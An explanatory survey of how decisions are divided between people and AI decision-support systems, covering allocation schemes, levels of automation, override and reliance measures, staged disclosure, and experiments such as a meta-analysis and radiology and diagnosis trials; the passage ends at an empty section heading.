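# Dividing decisions between people and AI: allocation, staged disclosure, overrides and appeals in decision-support systems

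## How a decision is divided between software and a person

A decision-support system is software that gives a person a prediction, score or recommendation for a decision that they or their organisation makes. Banks use such systems when granting loans, employers when hiring, and judges when setting bail. The idea is older than today's AI. *Automation* (2003), a chapter in a US Federal Aviation Administration design standard, describes decision aids as systems that support human decisions, unasked or on request, by narrowing the alternatives to a few or suggesting one.

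A hospital might have both software and a radiologist read X-rays for signs of cancer. The software has learned from many past scans and computes a score from the pixels of each new one. The radiologist looks at the same image but may also have met the patient and read the medical record. *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration* (Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues, 2025) attributes the different errors of people and AI to differences in the information they have and in how they process the same information. Because the radiologist and the software make mistakes on different scans, the hospital can gain from using both. To get that gain, it has to decide which scans the software handles, what the radiologist sees and when, and whose answer stands if the two disagree.

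### Forms of allocation

Allocation is the rule for which cases, or parts of a case, go to the software, to a person or to both. The hospital has at least four options.

The software can sort the scans, clearing those it scores as almost certainly normal and passing the rest to the radiologist. Researchers call it deferral when software decides some cases itself and hands over the others one by one. Sorting saves reading time, but nobody looks at the cleared scans, so nobody can catch a tumour the software missed in them.

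The software can instead advise on every scan. The radiologist then reads all of them with the score on the screen and signs each report. The radiologist has a chance to catch every software error but may miss some, and the hospital saves little or no reading time unless the advice speeds up each reading.

When software acts as a second reader, it assesses the scan separately from the radiologist. If they disagree, the same radiologist or a colleague looks at the scan again. Mistakes that both make go undetected because only disagreements prompt another look.

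The software can also decide subject to a human veto, so that its answer goes into the record unless the radiologist stops it. The radiologist formally has the final say, but under this arrangement doing nothing means accepting the software's answer.

*Toward a Human-AI Task Tensor* (2025) places arrangements like these on a scale by who holds the right to decide. As the scale moves toward full automation, human approval, where nothing happens until a person agrees, comes just before human veto. The paper classifies both as AI with decision rights. That seems debatable for approval, since a radiologist who must sign every report can in principle refuse any of them. The scale also has a mirror image, in which a person decides and the software approves or vetoes. A hospital comes close to this when it lets software call back scans that the radiologist has passed as normal.

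### From the Fitts list to levels of automation

The search for a general rule of allocation began in air traffic control. In 1951 Paul Fitts and nine co-authors wrote a report on a future air navigation system, and it contained eleven statements about what people and machines do better. De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, reprint them. People appeared to surpass the machines of the day in

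- detecting faint light or sound
- perceiving patterns
- improvising
- storing large amounts of information and recalling the relevant part
- reasoning inductively
- exercising judgement.

Machines appeared to surpass people in

- responding quickly and applying force precisely
- doing repetitive routine tasks
- storing information briefly and then erasing it
- reasoning deductively, computation included
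- doing many things at once.

Taken literally, the list is a rule to automate whatever the machine does better and leave the rest to the operator. The 2003 FAA chapter still contains nearly the same rule. Fitts and his co-authors were more careful. They warned that "we cannot foresee what machines can be built to do in the future", and they also based the decision on cost, training and the upkeep of skills. Their warning was sound, because software that reads a scan perceives patterns of light, which is the second item on the human side of the list.

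In 1963, Jordan raised a deeper objection, to the comparison itself. He accepted the facts in the list but held that people and machines complement each other and that designers should not rank one against the other. Dekker and Woods went further in 2002 and advised designers to drop the question of who does what. They attacked what critics call the substitution myth, the belief that a machine can take over a human task without changing the rest of the work. *De-skilling, Cognitive Offloading, and Misplaced Responsibilities* (2025) applies this criticism to current AI tools and describes a monitoring paradox, in which organisations install automation because it does a task better than people and then ask people to check it.

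De Winter and Dodou defend the list as a theory of what organisations automate. They argue that it captures the main pattern, in which organisations give machines the functions that machines perform better than people. That may well be right as a description, but it is less useful to a hospital whose software and radiologist can both do the whole job but make different errors.

In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) accepted the critics' point that automation changes human activity as well as replacing it, and treated the choice between person and machine as a matter of degree. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) summarises their model as having four functions (acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out an action), each of which can have its own level of automation. For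 example, scan-reading software might do nearly all of the analysis and propose a diagnosis but have no power to order a biopsy.

The levels themselves come from a ten-step scale, which the FAA chapter prints. At the bottom the system offers no help. Moving up, it

- offers a complete set of alternatives
- narrows them to a few
- suggests one
- carries out an action if the user approves
- gives the user a limited time to veto
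- acts and then informs the user
- acts and informs the user only on request
- acts and informs the user only if the system finds it necessary.

At the top of the scale, the automation acts without human involvement. The FAA chapter adds a rule that automation should go no further than suggesting a preferred option when uncertainty and risk are high.

One weakness of the scale is that it has only one dimension, so every step towards automation looks like a step away from human control. Shneiderman, cited in *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science*, argues that a system can have high levels of both. For example, software could measure every lesion automatically but let the radiologist inspect, correct or delete each measurement. Jamieson and Skraaning, two human-factors researchers, agree with a colleague that models of types and levels of automation may not describe how operators of complex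 systems behave. It is therefore safer to use the levels to describe designs than to predict how people will use them.

### Overrides, contests and staged disclosure

An override is a decision by the system's user that departs from the recommendation. For example, a radiologist overrides the software by reporting a tumour on a scan that it scored as normal. A contest is a demand by the person affected, here the patient, that someone review the decision and change it. The radiologist acts before the decision is final, usually with the recommendation on the screen. The patient acts afterwards, may know only the outcome, and has a right to a review only if the law or the hospital's rules provide one. Patients can also contest a decision in which the radiologist overrode the software, because they are challenging the decision rather than the recommendation.

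The override rate is the share of all recommendations that people override. For appeals, the overturn rate is the share of contested decisions that reviewers change, so it leaves out decisions that nobody contested.

How a recommendation is presented partly determines what a user does with it. Staged disclosure means showing the AI's output, or the reasons for it, in steps. Staging by time controls when the person sees the AI's answer. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a concurrent procedure, in which the person sees the case and the advice together, from a sequential one, in which the person first records a provisional judgement, then sees the advice, and then decides. Staging by depth controls how much the person sees. The radiologist might see only a score at first, then the region that raised it, then similar past scans. These can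 appear in a fixed order or when the radiologist clicks for more. A hospital can use either kind of staging or both.

The sequential procedure lets researchers see whether the advice changed anyone's mind. But Schoeffer and colleagues note that people may cling to their first answer, and that many workplaces never ask for one. Most laboratory studies use the sequential procedure. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies with objective measures of how well people use AI advice. Twenty used a sequential procedure and four used a concurrent one, with some using both. Findings from the sequential studies may not apply to a ward where the score is on the screen from the start.

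### A worked example with 1,000 cases

Suppose that a radiologist and an AI each answer yes or no on the same 1,000 scans, and that someone later establishes the truth.

| Who is right when working alone | Scans |
| --- | --- |
| Both | 700 |
| Only the AI | 150 |
| Only the person | 100 |
| Neither | 50 |

The AI alone reads 700 + 150 = 850 scans correctly, and the radiologist alone reads 700 + 100 = 800. Under a literal reading of the Fitts list, the AI should get the job, but the hospital would then misread the 100 scans that only the radiologist reads correctly.

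Now let the radiologist see the AI's answers and make the final decision. Where the two agree, assume that the radiologist keeps the shared answer, so 700 scans stay right and 50 stay wrong. Everything then turns on the 250 disagreements. Let a be the share of the 150 on which the radiologist follows the AI, which is right, and b the share of the 100 on which the radiologist follows the AI, which is wrong. The pair's score is

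700 + 150a + 100(1 − b).

With a = 0.8, the total is 700 + 120 + 60 = 880 when b = 0.4 and 700 + 120 + 20 = 840 when b = 0.8.

Over-reliance, measured by b, means following wrong advice, and under-reliance, measured by 1 − a, means rejecting right advice. The radiologist under-relies on 30 scans in both calculations, so the whole difference of 40 points comes from over-reliance, which rises from 40 scans to 80.

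Both results beat the radiologist's own 800, so both are cases of augmentation, in which the person does better with the AI than without it. Only 880 also beats the AI's 850. Hemmer and colleagues reserve the term complementary team performance (complementarity for short) for a pair that does better than either member alone. A hospital that only compared radiologists with and without the software would count the 840 as a success, although the software alone would have read ten more scans correctly.

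To beat the AI the pair needs 700 + 150a + 100(1 − b) > 850, which rearranges to

100(1 − b) > 150(1 − a).

The left side is the number of AI errors that the radiologist corrects, and the right side is the number of correct AI answers that the radiologist rejects. The radiologist and the AI together beat the AI alone exactly when the left side is larger. At a = 0.8, the radiologist rejects 30 correct answers, so b has to stay below 0.7.

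A radiologist who cannot tell good advice from bad follows it equally often in both groups, so a = b. The score is then 800 + 50a, which reaches its maximum of 850 only if the radiologist always follows the advice. Similarly, Schoeffer and colleagues prove that people who override correct and wrong recommendations at the same rate never, on average, score above the AI. They also show that the more accurate the AI is, the more of its recommendations a person must follow to have any chance of beating it. That share must exceed 40 percent when the AI is right 70 percent of the time, and 80 percent when it is right 90 percent of the time.

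Even perfect use of the advice (a = 1, b = 0) gets only 950 scans right, because the person and the AI are both wrong on the other 50. Hemmer and colleagues describe a case where exchanging reasons could correct both. A radiologist suspects a malignant cancer, the AI finds none, and the right answer is a benign growth. This requires more than two possible answers. On a yes-or-no question, two wrong readers give the same answer, so no disagreement prompts them to look again.

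The example also shows that the override rate alone is a poor measure of how well the radiologist uses the AI. With a = 0.8 and b = 0.4, the radiologist overrides the AI on 90 scans, 60 times rightly and 30 times wrongly. With a = 0.6 and b = 0.7, there are again 90 overrides, but 30 are right and 60 wrong, and the score falls to 820. Agreement is no better as a measure. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that a count of accepted advice includes cases in which the person would have given the same answer anyway. In the first calculation, the radiologist's final answer matches the AI's on 910 scans, but the two had agreed from the start on 750 of those.

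For this reason, many recent experiments count only disagreements. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sorts these cases by the person's first answer, the advice and the final answer, and derives two measures. Relative AI reliance, which equals a, is the share of cases with a wrong first answer and correct advice in which the person switches. Relative self-reliance, which equals 1 − b, is the share of cases with a correct first answer and wrong advice in which the person keeps the first answer. Both measures need a provisional judgement, because otherwise nobody knows what the radiologist would have answered alone.

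Older studies often count every case in which the final answer repeats the AI's error. Raees and Papangelis compare the two conventions. The choice between them changes the figures considerably, even for the same radiologist giving the same answers. At a = 0.8 and b = 0.4, counting only disagreements gives over-reliance on 40 of 100 scans, or 40 percent. The older convention adds the 50 scans that both got wrong, which raises over-reliance to 90 of 150, or 60 percent. It also lowers under-reliance from 30 of 150 scans (20 percent) to 30 of 850 (under 4 percent).

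Trust and automation bias can both lead people to rely on a system's advice. Trust is an attitude towards the system, while reliance is what a person does with its advice, so a radiologist short of time may follow software that he or she does not much trust. Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated recommendation over contrary information. The FAA chapter divides the resulting errors into errors of omission, such as overlooking a tumour because the software marked nothing, and errors of commission, such as accepting a mark without checking it or despite evidence against it.

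## Experiments on whether people with AI advice outperform either alone

In the example with 1,000 scans, the pair beat the AI alone only if the radiologist changed more of the AI's answers from wrong to right than from right to wrong. More than a hundred experiments since 2020 have tested whether people manage this. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of these experiments in a meta-analysis. On average, people with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI.

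### The meta-analysis of 106 experiments

Vaccaro and colleagues registered their plan in advance and searched three research databases for experiments from January 2020 to June 2023. A paper had to report an original experiment in which people and an AI system did a task together. It also had to give a numerical score for the person alone, the AI alone and the two combined, with enough detail to calculate how much participants' scores varied. Much early research on generative AI did not qualify because it omitted the score for the AI alone. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified. They contained 106 experiments and 370 results, because many experiments tested several versions of a system or scored performance in several ways.

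The experiments used different measures of performance, such as accuracy, error or quality, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted every result to Hedges' g. This is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (how far individual scores typically lie from the average), with a small correction for bias in small samples. A g of 0 means no difference, and by convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If people average 82 percent on a task with a standard deviation of 9 points, a g of −0.23 is a loss of about 2 percentage points.

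| Comparison | Hedges' g | 95 percent interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pair against the better of person or AI, all tasks | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Pair against the better, decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Pair against the better, creation tasks | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Pair against the better, where the person was better alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| Pair against the better, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
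| Pair against the person alone, all tasks | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |

The augmentation estimate in the last row, 0.64, is probably somewhat too high, because Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that researchers publish studies more readily when people improve with AI. They found no such signs for the comparison with the better of people or AI alone. That estimate is also stable, staying between −0.28 and −0.19 when any single result, experiment or paper is left out.

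However, nearly 98 percent of the variation in the first row reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance, so the average is a poor guide to any one system. The conditions under which human-AI pairs gain or lose matter more.

One such condition is the type of task. In a decision task, participants choose from a fixed set of options, such as whether a review is genuine or fake. In a creation task, they produce something open-ended, such as a text or an image. The difference between the two types is statistically significant, but only 34 results came from creation tasks, and the confidence interval for their average effect includes zero. MIT Sloan's press release, *Humans and AI* (2024), overstates this by describing creative collaborations as "often better than the best of humans or AI". Decision-support systems are used for decision tasks, where the average result was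 a loss.

The larger contrast depends on whether the person or the AI was better alone. Pairs outperformed both the person and the AI alone when the person was the better of the two. When the AI was better, people improved considerably with its help (g = 0.74) but still did worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. They illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong, who used the same interface and an AI of the same accuracy on several tasks.

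| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Pair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

As in the example with 1,000 scans, people who cannot tell good advice from bad score somewhere between their own accuracy and the AI's. On the hotel reviews, randomly accepting 78 percent of the advice that contradicted their own answers would be enough to lift people from 55 to 69 percent, so they could have reached that result without judging when to trust the AI. On the birds, random acceptance could not lift the pair above 81 percent, so participants must have told good advice from bad. This fits the explanation that Vaccaro and colleagues offer, but it remains a hypothesis because the experiments in the meta-analysis did not randomly assign whether people or the AI would be better.

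The finding also covers mainly systems in which a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, which were more than 95 percent of those studied. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance. Their average effect was positive (g = 0.22), but the interval (−0.42 to 0.87) is too wide to show whether such a division works better.

Most of the experiments also scored performance with a single measure such as accuracy, which treats all errors alike. A hospital might accept a radiologist working with AI who is slightly less accurate than the AI alone if the radiologist catches the rare errors that do the most harm.

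### Explanations and the acceptance of wrong advice

Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference between systems with and without explanations, though many designers hope that explanations will help people judge the AI's advice better. They also found no significant difference between systems that did and did not display the AI's confidence. An earlier experiment suggests why explanations might make so little difference on average.

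In eight earlier results reviewed by Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, the AI alone had outscored the person with the AI, even with explanations. They therefore chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Online workers classified 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews as positive or negative, or answered 20 logic questions from a law-school admission test. The AI was right on 84 percent of the reviews and 65 percent of the logic questions. Some participants worked alone. The others saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and most of them also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted the words or sentences behind the answer. About 100 people took part in each condition. Participants judging reviews could earn a bonus for accuracy above 90 percent, which they could not reach by copying the AI.

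People with AI advice scored higher than either people or the AI alone on all three tasks. On beer reviews, people alone scored 82 percent, the AI alone 84 percent, and people who saw the AI's answer and confidence 89 percent. Adding an explanation made no statistically significant difference on any of the tasks; on beer reviews, people who also saw one scored 88 percent.

On beer reviews and logic questions, participants who saw an explanation of the AI's answer followed its advice more often, whether or not it was right. They did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out in the overall scores. On book reviews, however, explanations were associated with 5 percent better performance when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues think the AI's mistakes on book reviews were obvious to most people, who may then have learned to rely on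 it less.

One version of the explanations was meant to make participants agree with the AI less often when it was unsure. It explained only the AI's preferred answer when the AI was confident, and otherwise gave the case for the two most likely answers. Participants did agree less often when the AI was unsure, but their accuracy did not improve significantly. Explanations written by a person did not help either, although participants rated them as more useful. A hospital therefore can't learn whether explanations prevent errors by asking its radiologists whether they like them.

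### Feedback as a possible missing ingredient

People can hardly learn when to distrust an AI if nobody tells them when it was wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examines the 74 studies for such feedback. The August 2026 version reports that only 10 studies, supplying 98 of the 370 results, gave outcome feedback, meaning that participants learned the right answer after a case. Berger and colleagues then repeated the comparison between the pair and the better of the person or AI alone, separating the results by whether participants received feedback and explanations.

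| Results | Number | Hedges' g | 95 percent interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| Explanations, no feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations and feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

The intervals here are Bayesian credible intervals, which contain the true value with 95 percent probability if the model is right. Only the estimate in the third row is clearly different from zero. For systems with explanations, Berger and colleagues estimate the difference between feedback and no feedback at 0.60, with an interval from 0 to 0.94. For systems without explanations, they found no sign that feedback mattered. They interpret this to mean that explanations help mainly when people can check them against outcomes. If so, Vaccaro and colleagues found no average effect of explanations because their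 analysis combined studies in which explanations helped with studies in which explanations did harm.

Berger and colleagues warn that their results are correlational. None of the 74 studies randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so the studies with feedback may have differed in other ways. They added each of the factors that Vaccaro and colleagues had considered to the analysis, and the direction of the effects held in all 12 models, but this check is limited because so few studies gave feedback. The feedback results also depend heavily on one paper, by Bansal and colleagues, which supplied 36 of the 98 according to the supplement. That share, more than a third, is approximate because the listed counts add up to less than 98.

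The experiment by Bansal and colleagues is some evidence against the hypothesis that feedback makes explanations useful. Participants in every condition got feedback after each case, and explanations were assigned at random, but people who saw explanations did not outscore those who saw only the AI's confidence. People working with the AI did outperform both people alone and the AI alone, but the experimenters had matched the AI's accuracy to that of people, which made this result more likely than in most other experiments.

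Berger and colleagues say the benefit of feedback might be larger than their figures show, because most studies average results over all cases, including the early ones, before anyone could have learned much. In three datasets with case-by-case records, participants came to agree more with a better-performing AI when they had informative signals to learn from. To outperform the AI, however, they also have to learn which of its answers to reject.

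### Whether participants could have known better

Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, argue that experimenters cannot conclude from poor scores that decisions are biased unless participants had enough information to work out the best choice. Participants must know the options, the possible outcomes and how the experimenter scores each answer. They must also know how often each outcome occurs and how the AI's output relates to it, unless the display gives the probability directly.

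Their example is an imaginary experiment on booking flights. An AI predicts whether each flight will be late, and participants lose 50 cents for booking a late flight or passing up a punctual one. They know that the AI is right 80 percent of the time and they see its confidence, but they are not told how often flights are late. The confidence figure gives the chance that the AI is right about flights of this kind in general, but participants also need the chance that it is right when it predicts a delay. Without this information, even a perfectly rational participant could not work out the best choice. A finding that people accept more wrong advice when the AI explains its predictions would therefore not show that they over-rely on it.

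Hullman and colleagues checked 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions published between 2018 and 2021. In 39, the researchers drew conclusions about flaws in human decisions. Only 10 of the 39 gave participants enough information in at least one condition, and only 7 did so in all conditions.

The objection is reasonable when applied to the usual measures of over-reliance. If a participant knows only that the AI is right 80 percent of the time and has no better guess of their own, the best policy is to follow the AI every time. An experimenter who measures over-reliance as the share of wrong advice that participants accept would record 100 percent, although no one with that information could have done better.

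This objection has much less force against comparisons between groups. Hullman and colleagues accept that a properly randomised experiment can show that one condition produced more accurate decisions than another, even if participants lacked information. The pooled figure of −0.23 therefore still describes how the pairs performed. But the objection undermines the inference from that figure that people use advice badly, since some of the shortfall may come from information the experimenters left out. The proportion of 10 in 39 also does not transfer directly to the 74 studies in the meta-analysis, which come from a partly different period and a wider range of publications.

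The finding on explanations also still holds, because Hullman and colleagues classified the experiment by Bansal and colleagues as one of the 10 that gave participants enough information, although they noted that the analysis used a different scoring rule from the payments. People can accept more wrong advice when it comes with explanations, even if they have the information they need to judge it. The practical lesson for workplaces is to provide that information where it is missing. A hospital that installs software without telling radiologists how often it is wrong, and on which kinds of scan, puts them in the same position as the participants in the flight example.

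### Learning from AI and sharing control with it

Two newer experiments bear on whether people can learn to use advice well and on who decides when a person takes part.

He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Tool and Tutor?*, tested the use of AI in both training and diagnosis with 336 second-year medical students at West China Hospital. After a one-hour lecture on lung disease, the students watched a 25-minute workshop on ten real cases. For half the students, the workshop included an AI's markings and its estimate of the chance of cancer, and the lecturer explained each marking. All the students then judged whether the nodules on 30 chest scans were cancerous, and half of each training group could see the AI's output as they did so. Biopsies or three years of follow-up had established the correct diagnoses.

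The main score added up right and wrong diagnoses, weighted by the student's confidence, and could range from −300 to 300. Among students with ordinary training, those who had the AI during the test scored about 60 points more than those without it. Among students who took the test alone, those who had trained with the AI scored about 22 points more than those who had not. Students with the AI in both phases scored highest. Having it in only one phase led students to raise fewer false alarms but miss more cancers, while students who had it in both phases made fewer errors of both kinds.

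An additional analysis measured how often students who had the AI during the test disagreed with it. When the AI was right, students who had trained with AI disagreed in 15.5 percent of cases, compared with 22.8 percent for those who had trained without it. When the AI was wrong, the rates were 65.5 and 66.7 percent, which did not differ significantly. Training with AI increased acceptance of right advice without increasing acceptance of wrong advice, whereas the explanations on beer reviews and logic questions had increased both. The analysis needs repeating because He and colleagues had not planned it as their main test.

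The experiment compared groups of students, so it demonstrates augmentation. Whether students also beat the AI depends on the AI's accuracy on the 30 scans. Given the disagreement rates above, students who had AI in both phases would beat it if it was right on fewer than about 81 percent of scans, while for students who had it only during the test, the threshold is about 75 percent. Better training widened the range of AI accuracy over which students would outscore the AI, but a sufficiently accurate AI would still outscore both groups.

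In these experiments, the person decides what to do with the advice. *Who Takes the Lead?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reversed the roles. A language model and a person each controlled a figure in a small maze, and the pair won when either figure reached the target. On every turn, the model chose whether to move its own figure or give the move to the person, with or without suggesting a direction. The experimenters controlled who had the shorter route by choosing where to place the figures.

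GPT 5.6 Sol, Qwen 3.8 27B and Command A+ solved nearly every maze alone. These three models almost always moved first when their own route was shorter or the two routes were equal. When the person had the shorter route, the models gave the person the first move in 78 to 83 percent of games. Command R, which solved only 22 percent of mazes alone, showed no such pattern. No model gave the person the first move without suggesting a direction.

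The stronger models therefore involved the person mostly where the person had an advantage, though they missed that advantage in roughly a fifth of games. This is thin evidence about people, because the only human players were four of the paper's authors and the models could work out the person's advantage from a complete map. A radiologist's advantage may come from a conversation with the patient that the software has no record of. The maze does show why a falling rate of human involvement need not mean worse allocation, since a capable model should involve the person less often when the person has nothing to add.

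### How far the results carry to workplaces

Most of these experiments assigned people to conditions at random, so they can show that a change in the display or training caused a change in accuracy, but it is less certain that their results apply outside the laboratory. Berger and colleagues classified all 370 results in the meta-analysis as coming from artificial laboratory or online settings in which participants had a single task. For 332 of them, participants attended one session, and the median number of cases was 30. A radiologist may read that many scans in a day and, over years of using the same software, could learn its weaknesses or stop checking it. A 15-minute session is too short to show either change. Trials in working services, such as the breast screening and child protection trials described in later sections, come closer to these conditions.

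The timing of the advice is more realistic in this sample. Participants saw the advice together with the case in 236 of the results and gave a provisional judgement first in only 114. Raees and Papangelis found in their review that asking for a provisional judgement first was more common, probably because they selected studies that measured reliance, which a provisional judgement helps to measure.

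Many participants were online workers or students, although some experiments used doctors. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference by type of participant, but the experiments varied so much that a real difference could easily have gone undetected. Specialists may also know things about a case that the AI does not, but such knowledge is of little use in tasks that any online worker can learn in a few minutes.

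The search for the meta-analysis ended in June 2023, so the AI systems are the part that has dated most. If AI has since overtaken people at a task, the figure for experiments in which the AI was better alone (−0.54) is a more relevant warning than the overall average. A more accurate AI leaves fewer errors for a person to correct and more right answers to reject by mistake. But people may also follow a visibly better system more closely, which would shrink the loss, and these experiments cannot show which effect is stronger with 2026 systems. In MIT Sloan's press release, Vaccaro advises organisations to check whether their people and AI together outperform either alone. For a hospital, that means scoring the radiologists, the current software and the two together on the same scans, and repeating the test when the software changes.

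## Experiments on the order and amount of information shown

If a hospital finds that its radiologists and software together do worse than the software alone, it can change what appears on the screen and when, before replacing the software or retraining the radiologists. Experiments have tested staged disclosure both by time and by depth of detail.

### How answering first can help or harm

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. A radiologist who sees the software's mark before studying the scan may look for reasons to agree with it and search the rest of the image less carefully. If the radiologist records a provisional judgement first, the mark can't influence that initial reading. Disagreement is also easier to notice, because a radiologist who has already written "normal" can see at once that this conflicts with the software's marking of a tumour.

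However, people can also anchor on their own answer. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, list several reasons from psychology why people seldom reverse a decision. They have already put effort into it, they look for evidence that confirms it, and reopening a finished case takes more work. The paper also cites research that links reversing a decision to more regret, even when the reversal improved the outcome. People may therefore keep a wrong provisional judgement even after receiving correct advice.

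In the example with 1,000 scans, the radiologist and the AI disagreed on 250, of which the AI was right on 150 and the radiologist on 100. Suppose that answering first makes the radiologist 10 percentage points less likely to follow the AI in both groups. The radiologist then avoids 10 errors by resisting wrong advice but makes 15 new ones by resisting right advice, for a net increase of five errors. Answering first would improve accuracy here only if it reduced acceptance of wrong advice by more than 1.5 times as many percentage points as it reduced acceptance of right advice. The required ratio rises as the AI becomes more accurate relative to the person.

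### Veterinary radiologists who answered first

Fogliato and colleagues tested the timing of AI advice with 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each radiologist examined 40 X-ray images of dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings were present. The AI gave a confidence figure for every finding, and a red triangle marked those at 60 percent or above. Eleven radiologists saw this output from the start. The other eight first recorded their own findings, then clicked to reveal the output and could revise their answers.

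The radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's output agreed with it less. When the AI flagged a finding, they marked it as present in 65 percent of cases, compared with 71 percent among those who saw the output first. This difference is significant at the paper's lenient threshold of 0.1, but not at the usual 0.05.

Findings just above and below the 60 percent threshold give clearer evidence of anchoring. The AI was almost equally confident about both groups but flagged only those above the threshold. Radiologists who saw the AI's output first marked 20 percent of the findings just below the threshold as present and 48 percent of those just above it. Among those who answered before seeing the AI's output, the rise was smaller, from 25 to 40 percent.

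Whether lower agreement with the AI is an improvement depends on how often the AI is right. The reference answers came from a majority vote of 10 to 13 other radiologists, who often disagreed with one another. Fogliato and colleagues therefore looked separately at the findings on which they expected radiologists to disagree least.

| Accuracy on the least disputed findings | Saw the AI first | Answered first |
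| --- | --- | --- |
| When the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| When the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |

Answering first was associated with accuracy four points higher when the AI was wrong and two points lower when it was right. If these differences held for other systems, answering first would raise overall accuracy only when the AI was right less than two-thirds of the time. The AI in this study was right on 94 percent of all findings. This calculation is rough because the differences are about as large as their margins of error.

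Across all findings, the two groups were 91 and 90 percent accurate, which is not a reliable difference. Overall accuracy is also a weak measure here, because only 7 percent of the findings were present and a radiologist who marked nothing would have scored 93 percent.

The eight radiologists who answered first showed clear signs of entrenchment. They changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, or about 5 percent of the number that had differed from the AI's. They were also less inclined to ask a colleague when they disagreed with the AI. For findings that they marked but the AI had not flagged, they wanted a second opinion in 6 percent of cases, compared with 11 percent in the other group. For findings that need immediate care, the figures were 9 and 22 percent. One hope for answering first is that a visible disagreement will prompt another look, but these radiologists sought fewer second opinions.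 These rates are uncertain because radiologists differed widely, and some never asked for a second opinion.

Radiologists who answered first and those who did not both spent an average of about 190 seconds on an image. But those who answered first rated the AI 2.5 out of 7 for making them faster, while the others rated it 4.2. The group that answered first also tended to find the AI useful less often, on 17 percent of images compared with 36 percent, though this difference is less certain.

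The radiologists had no clinical history to consult, and they knew that their answers would not affect any animal's treatment. In clinical practice, they might have taken more care over a disagreement.

### AI as a first or second opinion for doctors

A newer trial, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), involved a language model and 70 US doctors, nearly all in internal medicine, who were recruited between December 2024 and January 2025. In a one-hour session, each doctor worked through up to six written cases based on real patients. For each case, the doctor listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against them, chose a final diagnosis and proposed up to three next steps. Graders scored the answers on a 19-point scale without knowing whose they were.

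The AI was a version of GPT-4 with special instructions. It analysed the case itself and could then write a synthesis of its analysis and the doctor's, which set out where they agreed and disagreed and criticised each diagnosis. Twenty-seven doctors saw the AI's analysis before answering. The other 43 first answered using conventional resources such as Google or PubMed, a database of medical research. They then pasted the case and their answers into the AI and either kept their answers or revised them.

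| Condition | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| Conventional resources | 75% |
| AI second | 82% |
| AI first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The two orders did not differ reliably. Seeing the AI first gave an estimated advantage of 3.0 points, with a 95 percent interval from −1.7 to 7.6. The trial was large enough to detect a difference of 10 points, so it may have missed a smaller one. The interval makes it unlikely that answering first was better by more than about two points.

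Doctors scored higher with AI than with conventional resources, whether they saw its output first or second, but the evidence is stronger for AI first. The trial had no separate group without AI, so the 75 percent baseline comes from the first answers of the 43 doctors in the AI-second group, before they saw the AI's output. The 9.9-point gain for AI first is the difference between two groups that Everett and colleagues assigned at random. The 6.8-point gain for AI second is the change in the same doctors' scores after they saw the output, and some of it may come from looking at the case twice. Both gains are examples of augmentation, but neither group outscored the AI alone, so there is no evidence of complementarity.

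On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most for treatment, doctors who saw the AI's output first did 8.9 percent better than those who saw it second (interval 1.1 to 16 percent). The result is worth testing in another trial, but it was one of several secondary outcomes, and Everett and colleagues describe the whole trial as exploratory.

The doctors who answered first were much more willing to revise than the veterinary radiologists had been. On this part of the task, their scores rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 after they consulted the AI. Fourteen of the 43 exchanged nothing with the AI beyond the required input, yet all 14 changed their answers. One possible reason is that a doctor can add a diagnosis or a test to a written answer without giving up the rest of it, whereas a radiologist who has marked a finding as present can only keep or reverse that decision.

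In this trial, the AI was no less popular with doctors when it answered first. About 95 percent of doctors in both groups said they would use the tool in their daily work, but they had volunteered for a study of AI, so they may have been favourable from the start.

Everett and colleagues attribute the gains to their special instructions, because an earlier trial by some of the same researchers used the same cases with an ordinary chatbot and found no significant improvement. That explanation is plausible, but the new trial included no group with an ordinary chatbot. Its participants were also more used to generative AI. Only 8 percent had never used it, compared with 32 percent in the earlier trial.

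### When the AI follows the doctor's answer

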